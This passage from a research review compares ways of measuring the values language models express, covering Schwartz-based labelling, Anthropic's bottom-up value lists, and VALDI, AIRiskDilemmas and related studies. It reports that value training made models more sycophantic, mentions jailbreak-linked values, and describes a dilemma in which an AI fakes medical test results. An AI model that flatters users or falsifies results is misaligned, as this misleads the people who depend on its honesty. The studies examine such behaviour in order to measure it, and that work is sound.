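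Wu and Piper conclude that the models overrepresent common values, such as security and benevolence, and underrepresent rarer ones, such as power, achievement and hedonism. The detailed figures support this for power and hedonism, but not for achievement. Gemini identified achievement in 17.3% of each model's morals and 14.3% of the human ones. The evidence on power is thin, because GPT-4o identified it in only about 16 human morals and five written by the models.

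### Which patterns recur

The next table shows how much more or less often each value appeared in the model text than in the comparison text. The figures for the story morals are differences from the human morals, averaged over the two models. The figures for the dialogues are changes after a reply to the baseline prompt. All figures are in percentage points, but only their signs are comparable between studies, because the comment figures are based on shares of mentions and the others on shares of texts.

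| Value | Story morals, GPT-4o's labels | Story morals, Gemini's labels | Rewritten comments | Continued dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | +17 | +11 | +9 | +21 |
| Universalism | +9 | +13 | +13 | +19 |
| Security | +17 | +7 | −8 | +21 |
| Conformity | +2 | +3 | −4 | +16 |
| Tradition | +1 | −6 | −5 | +21 |
| Self-direction | +22 | +21 | No significant change | +6 |
| Hedonism | −2 | −3 | No significant change | +6 |
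| Power | −1 | −5 | No significant change | +16 |

Benevolence and universalism rise in every column. The labels come from three models and a trained detector, so the quirks of a single labeller are unlikely to explain the rise. The split between the two values is less certain because they are neighbours on Schwartz's circle and both concern other people's welfare. Their combined total is therefore safer to use. In the rewritten comments, that total rose from 42% to 64% of mentions.

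There is much less evidence that models generally suppress conservation values. Security became rarer only in the rewritten comments; in the originals, critics of Islam had often raised fears of terrorism. For tradition in the story morals, even the direction of the difference depends on the labeller. The safe replies in *Value FULCRA* also often support security and conformity, probably because the questions were about crime and other harms.

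The task can reverse the usual pattern. When Zhang and colleagues switched from a questionnaire to concrete dilemmas, tradition became relatively more important in all ten models, and universalism became relatively less important in eight.

Models also tend to express a narrower range of views than people do. Wu and Piper compared morals written in different languages for the same story and scored the similarity of each pair on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. The average was 0.68 for GPT-4o, 0.57 for Gemini and about 0.42 for people. The models had been told to answer as native speakers from each country, which should have made their answers more varied.

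Two studies that did not label values in text also found less variety among models than among people. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared people's and models' questionnaire answers on Schwartz's ten values and found that the models grouped tightly at the edge of the human range. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared human and model essays on 195 debates from *The New York Times*. It found that 65.3% of the main arguments in human essays were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% in model essays. On two-sided questions, people took a strong position in 76.1% of essays and models in 63.4%.

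A few models can be expected to show less variety than hundreds of people, since each person brings a different background. But the essays in *Argument Collapse* repeated one another's arguments even though they came from models by different companies. This finding does not depend on Schwartz's list or on a value detector, so it is a useful check on the labelled studies.

Schwartz's list leaves out some values that appear in text written by models. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) built a set of values from model-generated text, and one of them, rationality, had a correlation below 0.5 with every Schwartz value. *Values in the Wild* found that practical and epistemic values, which concern getting things done and reasoning well, dominate an assistant's replies. A detector limited to Schwartz's ten values either misses these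 values or assigns them to the nearest label, such as achievement.

Exact rates are the least reliable results because they depend so much on the labelling model. In the story morals, replacing GPT-4o with Gemini as the labeller raised the measured rate of security in the human texts from 17% to 65%. This change is far larger than any difference between people and models in the same study.

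## Value lists drawn from an assistant's own replies

A list taken from psychology limits a detector to values that researchers chose in advance. Researchers can instead build a list from the bottom up by having a language model describe the values in each of an assistant's replies in free text, then sorting the descriptions into groups. *Values in the Wild* was the first study to do this on a large scale. Anthropic's researchers carried it out on conversations with Claude, the company's own assistant.

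### From conversations to 3,307 values

The researchers began with a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, 91% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rated how much subjective judgement each request called for on a four-level scale, from questions like what the capital of France is to questions like whether the user would be happier on a rural homestead or in a tech job. The researchers kept the 308,210 conversations (44%) rated in the top two levels.

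Claude 3.5 Sonnet then named the values in the assistant's turns in one to four words each, without a list to choose from. Its instructions were to look for user values the assistant endorsed, values the assistant promoted through its own choices, and considerations it added or used to redirect a request. For example, if a user complains that their job does not match their role, the model might label a suggestion to reshape the role "personal agency" and a suggestion to use the mismatch to learn new skills "professional growth".

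Two examples from a public collection of chats show which values the prompt detects. In one, the assistant shortened the title of an artificial cake for a shop's website, and the labels were helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence. In the other, a user asked for proof that currency trading is forbidden in Islam. The assistant described both sides of the debate and recommended asking a scholar, and the labels were epistemic humility, religious respect, neutrality and deference to expertise. The labels for the second reply are informative because another assistant might well have answered differently, while the labels for the cake title would fit almost any competent answer.

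A separate prompt extracted only the values that users stated explicitly. If someone planning a family reunion says they want to strengthen family bonds, "family bonds" counts. Mentioning that one venue is cheaper does not count as stating a concern for relatives with less money.

Only the prompt for Claude's turns covered implied values, which makes the two sets of results hard to compare. Claude's turns contained an average of 4.0 values per conversation and users' turns 1.48, and 54.9% of conversations had no user values. The researchers contrast Claude's few dominant values with the more varied values of its users, but some of that contrast probably comes from the difference in prompts.

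To protect privacy, nobody read the conversations, and the software deleted any label that appeared in only one or a few of them. The 3,307 remaining values are therefore not a complete list of what the model found.

### How well people agree with the extracted values

To check the labels, six reviewers looked at 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback and approved the extracted values in 79 of them (98.8%). However, the reviewers saw the model's answer first and judged whether it was reasonable, a test that many different answers could pass. The researchers did not measure whether reviewers agreed with one another.

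Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, gave the same extraction prompt a harder test. They used a small Mistral model instead of Claude and selected 15 of the values the model found. For each value, three people read 100 replies that the model had labelled with that value. They saw the model's label mixed with three others and could choose any of them or none.

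On average, at least one of the three people chose the model's label in 77% of the replies. The figure was 99% for violence and 97% for deception, but 54% for curiosity and 38% for empathy. In 46% of the replies, the three people had no answer in common. The gap between 77% and 98.8% may be partly due to the Mistral model being weaker than Claude, and is probably also partly due to the easier test in the original study.

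Both groups of reviewers had trouble with values that nearly every assistant expresses. People expect a chatbot to sound empathetic, so they tend to mark empathy only when a reply shows more of it than usual. The extraction prompt has no such threshold. Helpfulness and professionalism, the two most common values in *Values in the Wild*, raise the same problem.

### Five groups

To organise the 3,307 labels, software converted each one into numbers that represent its meaning and grouped labels with similar numbers. Claude 3.5 Haiku proposed broader categories for these groups and assigned each label to one. Repeating the process reduced the labels to 266 categories, then 26, then five. The researchers edited the names and descriptions by hand.

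| Group | Share of value mentions | Examples of what it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | Resourcefulness, dedication to craft, economic growth |
| Epistemic | 22.2% | Conciseness, foresight, evidence-based reasoning |
| Social | 21.4% | Empathy, religious tolerance, cooperation |
| Protective | 13.9% | Anti-corruption, security, human rights |
| Personal | 11.1% | Hope, work-life balance, patient autonomy |

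Practical and epistemic values together make up 53.6% of all mentions. The program produced five groups because the researchers told it to, and the shares depend on where it drew the boundaries between them. For example, it put the cluster "Compliance and accountability" under practical values but "Legal and regulatory compliance" under protective values.

The filter for subjective requests kept technical work. The prompt's examples of mostly subjective requests included questions about how to design an application or scale a database. An assistant that often gets such questions will express many practical values, whatever its character.

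The five most common values account for nearly 24% of all mentions, while three quarters of the values each appear in less than 0.04% of conversations (fewer than about 125 conversations). Many of the rare values are tied to particular tasks. Judged by adjusted residuals, "healthy boundaries" is typical of relationship advice, "historical accuracy" of questions about controversial events, and "human agency" of discussions about the ethics of technology.

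The open list also included values that a list of desirable values would leave out. "Dominance", "amorality" and "sexual exploitation" each appeared in less than 0.16% of conversations. They clustered in certain tasks, which led the researchers to possible jailbreaks, or prompts that get around a model's safety training. With a Schwartz-based list, the same replies might have been labeled only as opposing benevolence or conformity, along with many milder cases.

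### What the list of 54 values offers for the same replies

The next table lists the ten most common values in *Values in the Wild* beside the closest labels in the taxonomy of Kiesel and colleagues. The matches are approximate, and another annotator might choose different labels.

| Value found in Claude's replies | Share of conversations | Closest of the 54 labels | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
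| Helpfulness | 23.4% | Be helpful | Benevolence: caring |
| Professionalism | 22.9% | Be capable | Achievement |
| Transparency | 17.4% | Be honest | Benevolence: caring |
| Clarity | 16.6% | None | |
| Thoroughness | 14.3% | Be capable | Achievement |
| Efficiency | 6.6% | Be capable | Achievement |
| Technical excellence | 6.1% | Be capable | Achievement |
| Authenticity | 6.0% | None | |
| Analytical rigor | 5.5% | Be logical | Universalism: objectivity |
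| Accuracy | 5.3% | Be logical or Have an objective view | Universalism: objectivity |

"Be logical" and "Have an objective view" cover the last two rows fairly well, but only because Kiesel and colleagues added them to Schwartz's items. Analytical rigor would have no obvious place in a list of ten or 19 values.

The other matches can mislead. An annotator who labelled every thorough answer "be capable", which belongs to achievement, would make an assistant look self-enhancing. The same assistant would look self-transcendent if ordinary helpfulness counted as "be helpful", which belongs to benevolence. A reply that shortens the title of an artificial cake could count towards both of these opposite sides of Schwartz's circle, although it has nothing to do with either. Leaving both labels off would be more accurate, but the profile would then omit much of what *Values in the Wild* found.

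Whether that omission matters depends on what counts as a value. Clarity and conciseness are qualities of good writing that nearly every assistant tries to provide. The researchers considered excluding such baseline values but kept them because they make up so much of what Claude expresses.

They also ran a stricter prompt that counted only values the assistant stated explicitly and ignored the politeness and professionalism expected of any assistant. Intellectual honesty, harm prevention and epistemic humility then became prominent, though even intellectual honesty reached only 2.6%. Two of these three are epistemic and none is practical. The evidence that Schwartz's values omit something important is therefore stronger for epistemic values than for practical ones, many of which appear only if researchers count competent work as a value.

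The researchers found an equivalent in their own list for each of Schwartz's values, but some matches are loose. For example, they link stimulation to clusters such as "Intellectual curiosity and exploration" and "Playfulness and humor", but a reply can show curiosity about tax law without offering excitement or challenge.

### Supporting and resisting users

A further prompt classified how Claude responded to the user's values. The examples in the table are shortened from the instructions.

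| Response | Share of conversations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% | Builds enthusiastically on the user's economic views |
| Mild support | 14.5% | Helps in a measured way with complex emotions |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% | Processes a value-laden request without adding to it |
| Reframing | 6.6% | Turns religious and national pride towards service to humanity |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% | Steers aggressive marketing towards more ethical methods |
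| Strong resistance | 3.0% | Refuses to help breach someone's privacy |
| No user values | 35.7% | Answers a purely technical question |

When users expressed or clearly implied a value, Claude supported it in about 66% of conversations and resisted it in about 8%. Reviewers approved 90% of these classifications, but found that the prompt produced the label "strong support" too often when a user had asked for persuasive text. Such text is written in the user's voice, so it is weak evidence of the assistant's own values.

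Strong resistance usually occurred when users wanted harmful or explicit content. Users in those conversations tended to express values such as "rule-breaking" and "moral nihilism", and Claude responded with "ethical boundaries" or "harm prevention". Reframing was typical of conversations about mental health and relationships. For example, a user might express a wish for self-improvement or physical attractiveness, and Claude would respond with "emotional validation".

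Claude also expressed the same value as the user in 20.1% of supportive conversations in which the user had expressed a value, but in 1.2% of those with strong resistance. When users expressed self-compassion, Claude did too 68% of the time. The figure for professionalism was 69%, but it is less revealing because professionalism appears in 23% of all conversations. If the assistant endorses a user's value, the extraction prompt also counts it as the assistant's own, so the method itself produces some overlap.

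### Four axes for three newer models

Comparing models on 3,307 values is impractical, so in July 2026 Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* reduced them to four axes. The researchers first merged the values by hand into 339. They then sampled 309,815 subjective conversations from May 2026, about 5,000 for each combination of model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7) and language (the 20 most used on Claude.ai).

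This time the labelling model had a fixed list and marked each of the 339 values as present or absent, which made the method more like ordinary value detection. The list came from older Claude models, so it would miss any kind of value that first appeared in the newer ones.

A statistical technique called dimensionality reduction then looked for values that tend to occur together. Replies with warmth, for instance, often have encouragement too, but less often accuracy. Each axis is a weighted combination of values, and a conversation's position on it depends on which of them are present:

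- **Deference vs. Caution:** accommodation and respect for preferences, against responsible guidance and harm reduction.
- **Warmth vs. Rigor:** positive framing and encouragement, against accuracy and transparency.
- **Depth vs. Brevity:** nuance and critical thinking, against brevity and compliance.
- **Candor vs. Execution:** honesty and intellectual humility, against optimisation and a focus on results.

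The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* points out that only the first two of the four pairs behave as opposites, though the names suggest that all four do. Depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation, as could candor and execution. The axes also overlap, since transparency contributes to both rigor and candor, and accommodation to both deference and brevity.

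Before calculating the axes, the researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. The four axes account for 15% of the variation that remained. If all 339 values varied equally and independently, any four axes would account for only about 1%, so the patterns are real. But the axes leave out most of the variation, so two conversations with the same position on all four axes can still express very different values.

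The next table shows the models' average positions on the first three axes, in standard deviations from the mean of all conversations.

| Axis | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. Caution | 0.14 towards deference | 0.09 towards deference | 0.24 towards caution |
| Warmth vs. Rigor | 0.17 towards warmth | 0.10 towards rigor | About 0.07 towards rigor |
| Depth vs. Brevity | 0.14 towards brevity | 0.08 towards brevity | 0.23 towards depth |

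The figure of 0.07 is calculated from the other two in its row, because three equal groups must average about zero. Opus 4.7 is slightly behind Opus 4.6 on rigor by this figure, although Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as the model that leans most towards rigor. On the fourth axis, Opus 4.7 leans towards candor and Opus 4.6 towards execution.

These differences are small. The largest, between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on caution, is 0.38 standard deviations. If positions are roughly normally distributed, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models did not differ. A user would hardly notice this in one chat, but might over many. In the descriptions that accompany the labels, Opus 4.7 more often warns of risks without being asked and criticises the user's work, while Sonnet 4.6 more often jokes and affirms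 the user's ideas.

Language affected warmth and candor the most. Claude's replies were warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. They leaned most towards candor in Dutch and towards execution in Indonesian. English replies were the most cautious, and Arabic replies were the most deferential. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of its quality.

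The adjustments make it less likely that these differences come from what people asked, but they cannot account for anything the labels don't cover, such as how formally users write. The researchers do not know how much of the variation between languages comes from training data, how much comes from different conversational norms, or how much of it users would want.

### When Claude labels Claude

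Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, also did the labelling. It may recognise its own way of being warm more easily than another model's, or overlook habits that it shares with the others. *Values in the Wild* raises the same concern about its own work, noting that a model trained to be helpful may be inclined to find helpfulness. But it also suggests that Claude may understand the principles behind Claude's replies better than an outsider would.

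A detector can also make different errors in different languages. For example, the labelling model might mark routine Hindi politeness as warmth. According to The Decoder, Anthropic checked for this by translating 800 conversations into eight languages. The content stays the same in translation, so a change in the labels suggests an error in the detector or the translation rather than a difference in the assistant's values. Anthropic also reviewed labels by hand, but does not rule out some remaining bias.

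Anthropic is also reassured that the profiles match what people think of the models. For example, users had complained that Opus 4.7 hedges, and Anthropic had described Sonnet 4.6 as warm at launch. The Decoder objects that a match with Anthropic's own descriptions is not an independent check. Having another company's model label a sample of the same conversations would be more convincing, though privacy makes this harder to arrange.

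Anthropic has released newer models since the study, so the profiles do not describe its current ones. The company suggests repeating the method before and after each release to find unexpected changes.

### A lexicon from 33 models

A list drawn from one assistant may suit only that assistant. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (GPLA) covers text from many models and adapts an older method from psychology. The psycho-lexical approach assumes that language has words for whatever matters to people. Psychologists traditionally collected value words from dictionaries, asked people to rate them, and looked for groups of words whose ratings rose and fell together. GPLA automates this process in five steps:

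1. One model splits existing collections of model-written text into short statements, such as a preference for a creative job over a highly structured one.
2. A second model names the values behind each statement. For handing found money to a police officer, it might name honesty and altruism.
3. A program removes near-duplicates and keeps the more frequent word of each pair. Autonomy (14,971 occurrences) and well-being (14,701) are among the most frequent values.
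4. The researchers give 33 language models 21 different prompts, each of which steers the model towards particular values. This produces 693 test subjects, and a further model scores the values in their answers.
5. A technique called principal component analysis finds the values that vary together.

The five resulting factors are social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. In tests against Schwartz's values, they fitted new measurements of the models better, predicted scores on a safety benchmark better, and worked better as targets for training.

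The first test favours the new factors because they came from the same kind of data, whereas Schwartz's structure came from people. The 693 subjects are 33 models in 21 roles each, so the factors partly describe how values go together when a model follows an instruction to adopt them. They may not describe how models differ without an assigned role.

GPLA's five factors look very different from the five groups in *Values in the Wild*, although both lists come from model-written text. Clarity and thoroughness, so common in Claude's conversations, have no factor of their own in GPLA. This is partly because the methods answer different questions:

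| List | Texts | What puts two values together |
|---|---|---|
| *Values in the Wild*, five groups | Ordinary conversations with Claude | Similar meaning |
| Anthropic's four axes | Ordinary conversations with Claude | Appearing in the same conversations |
| GPLA, five factors | Existing collections, then answers from steered models | Being high or low in the same steered models |

If every model expresses clarity equally often, clarity can be the most common value in a count and still contribute nothing to a factor analysis, which depends on differences between models. So a bottom-up list reflects the researchers' choices as well as the texts. Rationality comes closest to a shared result, because epistemic values are also prominent in Claude's replies and are hard to place on Schwartz's circle.

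### Training models towards chosen values

Arora and colleagues studied how values are connected inside a model by training models to express one value more and observing what else changed. Counting values does not show these connections.

Arora and colleagues treat a value as a trait that a reply can display, such as empathy, humor or privacy. They decided against Schwartz's values because those values presuppose an agent with preferences about the world, are hard to interpret, and are hard to express in a chatbot's replies. The first reason is a fair objection to giving chatbots a questionnaire. The third is less convincing, because annotators and detectors have found Schwartz's values in many kinds of text, including chatbot replies.

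Their training data came from four collections in which each question has two replies, one marked as better. For each of the 15 values, they selected the pairs in which only one reply expressed it. If that reply was marked as worse, they reversed the ranking so that training always rewarded the value. The sets ranged from 637 pairs for violence to 66,509 for empathy. They then trained eight open models from three families separately on each set, using a method that makes the preferred reply more likely than the other.

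The researchers tested the trained models on 6,360 writing tasks covering 212 political topics, from essays to bad raps, and extracted the values in the answers. Models trained towards one value also expressed related values, and sometimes contrasting ones. Training towards positive values made the models' answers to harmful questions safer. Training towards each of the 15 values made the models' language more human-like. The models also became more validating and sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear.

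A developer who trains an assistant for honesty could therefore change its scores for several other values unintentionally. Under Schwartz's circular model, the developer would expect scores for neighbouring values to rise and scores for opposite values to fall. A list sorted by meaning provides no basis for such predictions, so the developer has less to check a surprising result against.

The same Mistral model selected the training pairs and labelled the results, which weakens the evidence. If it mislabels follow-up questions as curiosity, training will produce more follow-up questions and the labels will show more curiosity. The human reviewers often confused curiosity with engagement. The rise in human-like language does not depend on the value labels in the test answers, so this problem affects it less.

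### Coverage or comparison with people

The main advantage of a bottom-up list is that it can include values that a fixed list omits or groups together. In the earlier example of advice about opening a bakery, annotators could reasonably disagree about whether trying a market stall first counts as objectivity. A model with no fixed list could write "testing before committing". It could also distinguish a patient's autonomy from a learner's, whereas both would probably fall under self-direction in a Schwartz-based list.

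A list drawn from an assistant's own replies can't be used to compare the assistant with people around the world, because nobody has asked them how much they care about values such as thoroughness or testing before committing. A survey-based list makes this comparison possible. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) put 55 questions from the World Values Survey to Claude Sonnet, both directly and as requests for advice, and compared the answers with data from 90 countries. Claude's profile was closest to those of Northern European and English-speaking countries. Because the questions were ones on which countries differ most, the results are better evidence of which countries Claude resembles than of how far it is from people in general.

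Researchers can compare assistants with either kind of list, but a list drawn from one assistant's replies can favour that assistant. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* used the 3,307 values from Claude's conversations to write dilemmas for twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. One dilemma was whether an internet company should charge poor rural communities less than wealthy cities. Claude Opus 4 argued for the lower prices on grounds of fairness, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stressed profitability.

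In the dilemmas that divided the models most, Claude models put more weight on ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity, and OpenAI's models on efficiency. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok emphasised emotional depth more often. The researchers acknowledge that the list leans towards values Claude expresses strongly, and that most of the judges were also Claude models. A value common in Grok's replies but rare in Claude's might be missing from the list. Building the list from all the assistants' replies would avoid this bias.

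Bottom-up lists also change easily. One study grouped the 3,307 values into 266 clusters, another merged them into 339 values, and a new sample would produce a third set. Researchers can compare results from different years only if they keep the list and the labelling model fixed, as Anthropic could do with its 339 values. Schwartz's definitions have changed much less, although annotation rules still vary between studies.

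For a profile of an assistant, a Schwartz-based list with a few additions is the best compromise. Researchers could run an open extraction on a sample of replies, see which common values have no good match in Schwartz's list, and add labels for them. Kiesel and colleagues extended Schwartz's items in much the same way. For chatbots, thoroughness and candor about uncertainty would be sensible additions. Researchers should leave these labels out of the higher-order totals, so that a careful answer about a database does not count as ambition or kindness.

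## Whether a profile reveals an assistant's priorities

An assistant's priorities show when two values call for different advice and it has to favour one. How often each value appears in its replies doesn't show which it would favour. Even with a good value list, accurate labels and varied prompts, finding security in nearly three times as many replies as self-direction wouldn't establish that the assistant puts security first.

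### From frequency to rank

In this invented example, an assistant answers 1,000 requests:

| What is at stake | Requests | Replies supporting security | Replies supporting self-direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only security | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Only self-direction | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Both, in conflict | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Neither | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 520 | 180 |

Security appears in 52% of the replies and self-direction in 18%, because users asked more often about topics like gas leaks and passwords. But when the two values conflicted, the assistant favoured self-direction four times out of five.

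A value's rate in the profile can also understate its priority. An assistant that would never lie has little reason to mention honesty when nobody asks it to lie, so honesty could rank above every other value and still appear rarely.

Giving two assistants the same prompts makes their rates comparable, but the rates don't show how either assistant ranks its values. If one assistant mentions security more often, it may give security more weight, or it may just add more warnings to advice that is otherwise the same.

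### Stated values and expressed values

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* compares the values in a model's advice with the values the model endorses when asked. Its test, VALDI, uses 4,941 requests for advice. GPT-4o wrote them by turning 1,194 situations from six existing datasets into casual messages, with a different motive behind each version. In one, the user fears that nearby farmers will lose their corn crop and asks whether to warn stores, even if prices crash. GPT-4o was told not to name values in the messages, so the models being tested had to work out what was at stake.

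Each model did three tasks:

1. State whether advice to the user should encourage, discourage or be neutral towards each of Schwartz's ten values.
2. Give advice immediately.
3. Reason in four steps and then give advice.

Two prompted models, together called ValueJudge, labelled the advice. GPT-4.1-mini marked which values were present, and GPT-4.1 classified the advice as supporting, opposing or just discussing each one. A value counted as present only if removing it would change the recommendation. Two people labelled a sample and agreed at a kappa of 0.81 on presence and stance together. For presence alone, the paper gives 0.75 in one place and 0.81 in another. ValueJudge agreed with the human labels at 0.62, so its errors probably account for some of the gap between stated and expressed values.

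The researchers measured the match with macro-F1 over the three stances and counted an absent value as neutral. These are the results for 500 of the scenarios:

| Model | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 (8 billion parameters) | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

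All four models beat random labels but were far from a perfect match. Reasoning before answering lowered the score for three models and raised it for Gemini. The differences were small but statistically significant.

Random labels are a weak baseline, though, because GPT-4o's stated values changed little from one scenario to the next. It endorsed self-direction in 85% of them, benevolence in 82% and security in 81%. Suppose every scenario were given the same labels, with these three values and universalism marked as supported and the other six as neutral. Going by the published percentages, those labels would match GPT-4o's stated values at an F1 of about 0.52, which is better than GPT-4o's own advice did. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the fixed labels rely on knowing the averages, but it suggests that the stated values mostly reflected a general outlook and depended little on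 the particular case.

Much of the gap also comes from values that the advice doesn't mention. GPT-4o took a side on an average of 4.7 of the ten values when asked directly, but its advice after reasoning contained an average of 2.0. It endorsed benevolence in 82% of scenarios, but ValueJudge found benevolence in 25% of that advice. ValueJudge uses a narrow definition, which requires the welfare of a specific person close to the user to be a central reason. GPT-4o also stated in 49% of scenarios that advice should discourage power. Advice can avoid serving power without arguing against it, but this counts as a mismatch in the score.

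The results show that researchers can't substitute a model's stated values for the ones in its advice. To show that models often advise against what they endorse, the researchers would need to count direct contradictions separately from omissions.

### Values that drop out after reasoning

VALDI also tracks which values in GPT-4o's reasoning are still present in its final advice. The percentages below follow from the published counts.

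| Value | Scenarios with the value in the reasoning | Still present in the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 4,393 | 68% |
| Self-direction | 3,684 | 55% |
| Benevolence | 2,235 | 51% |
| Universalism | 1,655 | 51% |
| Tradition | 487 | 40% |
| Achievement | 1,815 | 38% |
| Conformity | 2,858 | 35% |
| Hedonism | 687 | 19% |
| Stimulation | 999 | 17% |
| Power | 1,050 | 17% |

The researchers call this loss suppression, and suggest that training models to give socially acceptable answers may cause it. But someone who reasons well should also discard some considerations. A person deciding whether to report a dangerous workplace might think about their reputation, conclude that other people's safety matters more, and leave reputation out of the final answer. A ranking of their priorities should record that safety outweighed reputation in this case.

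Survival rates may therefore be better evidence of priorities than plain frequencies. However, they record only whether a value appears, and power may have come up in the reasoning mainly as something to avoid. Four reasoning steps also have more room for values than one short reply. A better measure would include only cases in which the reasoning supports two values that call for different advice, and would record which value the advice follows.

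The researchers also tried to bring GPT-4o's advice closer to its stated values. Rewriting the finished advice up to twice raised the F1 score from 0.45 to 0.58, while revising only the reasoning raised it from 0.43 to 0.44. ValueJudge both guided the rewriting and scored the results, which favours the method. But in blind comparisons, people also chose the rewritten advice in 65% of the cases where they had a preference. An editing step can therefore change an assistant's profile without changing the underlying model, so a profile describes the whole product.

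### Whose values a label records

All these labels record the values a reader perceives in a text. Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) object to this in *Value Portrait* and add that the labels may reflect the annotators' stereotypes.

Han and colleagues tested the value labels on 20 items from the dataset of Qiu and colleagues and 20 from *Value FULCRA*. About 40 people per item said whether they would say or do the same thing, and then filled in Schwartz's 21-item questionnaire. Han and colleagues reasoned that people who value universalism, for example, should be more inclined to agree with an item that expresses it. The original label passed this test for only one item in the first set and two in the second. People who valued universalism were less likely to agree with "I bought her gifts from Amazon Prime", which had been labelled universalism.

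This is weaker evidence against the labels than it looks. A study with 40 people would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about half the time, and 20 items is a small sample of each dataset. Agreeing with a text is also different from recognising which value it appeals to. For example, "you should visit a sick friend" clearly appeals to benevolence, but nearly everyone might agree with it, so their answers wouldn't distinguish people who rank benevolence high from those who rank it low.

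Han and colleagues used correlations instead of readers' labels to match replies to values. They collected 104 questions from chatbot users, Reddit and an advice column, and GPT-4o wrote five replies to each. Then 681 people rated how similar the replies were to their own thoughts, with an average of 46 people per reply. A reply became a test item for a value if its ratings had a correlation of at least 0.3 with the raters' questionnaire scores for that value.

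Some of the links make sense. People who valued conformity tended to agree with advice to involve a trusted adult when a friend uses drugs (0.53). Other links are surprising. Advice to a lonely person to contact family, old friends or colleagues appealed more to people who valued achievement (0.49) and less to people who valued benevolence (−0.34).

The surprising links may reveal something about who likes which advice, but many are probably noise. Han and colleagues tested 5,200 links between replies and values, and 549 were strong enough to count, whether positive or negative. With 46 people per reply, about 220 would be that strong by chance even if no link were real.

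They then asked 44 models how similar each reply was to their own thoughts. Most models favoured benevolence, security and self-direction over tradition, power and achievement. With this method, annotators don't have to guess what a text expresses, but the results show how a model judges replies written by GPT-4o, not what it writes itself. This is another measure of stated values, which VALDI gives reason to doubt match the values in a model's advice.

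### Choices between conflicting values

Making models choose between two actions is a more direct way to find their priorities. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) infer revealed preferences from such choices and distinguish them from stated and expressed preferences. They argue that expressed preferences depend too much on how users frame a conversation.

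The AIRiskDilemmas dataset contains 3,000 dilemmas for an AI system. In one, the system discovers that another AI has been faking some of its medical test results, but reporting this would halt promising trials for terminally ill patients. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas and listed the values behind each action, using 16 categories that the researchers drew from Anthropic's and OpenAI's published principles for their models. Human annotators checked 150 dilemmas and gave an average rating of 4.25 out of 5 for how well the values supported the actions.

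When a model chooses one action over another, the values behind the chosen action are scored as winning against the values behind the other. Chiu and colleagues turned these wins and losses into Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players. A win against a highly rated value raises a rating more than a win against a low-rated one.

These rankings were very different from those based on the models' direct answers about which of two values mattered more. For both GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, privacy ranked 14th based on direct answers and first based on choices. Across all 16 values, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude.

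Privacy also illustrates the difference between rank and frequency. Few everyday requests put privacy at risk, and it isn't among the ten most common values in *Values in the Wild*, where most conversations were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The comparison is only illustrative, because the two studies used different Claude models and value lists.

The choices also showed differences between models that might look similar in ordinary use. Care ranked in the top three values for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, but 10th for GPT-4.1 and 11th for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one dilemma, an AI writing teacher is told to grade only technique, but a student's essay hints at trouble at home. Gemini and DeepSeek chose to alert a human, while the other two did not. Letting models reason for longer made little difference to how they ranked values.

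Even with wins counted, these rankings may partly reflect risk avoidance rather than a model's priorities among values. Most of the dilemmas involve a risky action, such as deceiving people or violating their privacy. A model that simply avoids the riskier action will produce wins for whichever values support the safer one. Privacy may rank first partly because the dataset includes privacy violations as a risk, which often makes protecting privacy the cautious choice. To test this, researchers would need dilemmas in which protecting privacy is the riskier action. Claude also supplied the value labels for its own choices, which could favour particular patterns.

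The strongest evidence that the rankings are meaningful is that they correlate with results on a different test, HarmBench. It measures how well models resist harmful requests, such as requests for help with cybercrime, which AIRiskDilemmas does not cover. Across 28 models, those that ranked privacy higher tended to be safer on HarmBench (a correlation of 0.51), and those that ranked care higher tended to be less safe (−0.48). Six of the 16 values had a statistically significant correlation, compared with about one expected by chance. However, many of the models belong to the same families, so they are not 28 independent cases.

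### Predicting longer conversations

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Tim tested whether rankings from single replies also hold in longer conversations. The data came from *Stress-Testing Model Specs*, the study that used values from Claude's conversations to write dilemmas. Its 43,960 questions each set two of 3,302 values against each other. A grader had scored every reply from 0 to 6 on both values, and Tim counted the value with the higher score as the winner.

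Tim used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each value a strength, θ, and predicts:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(θA − θB))

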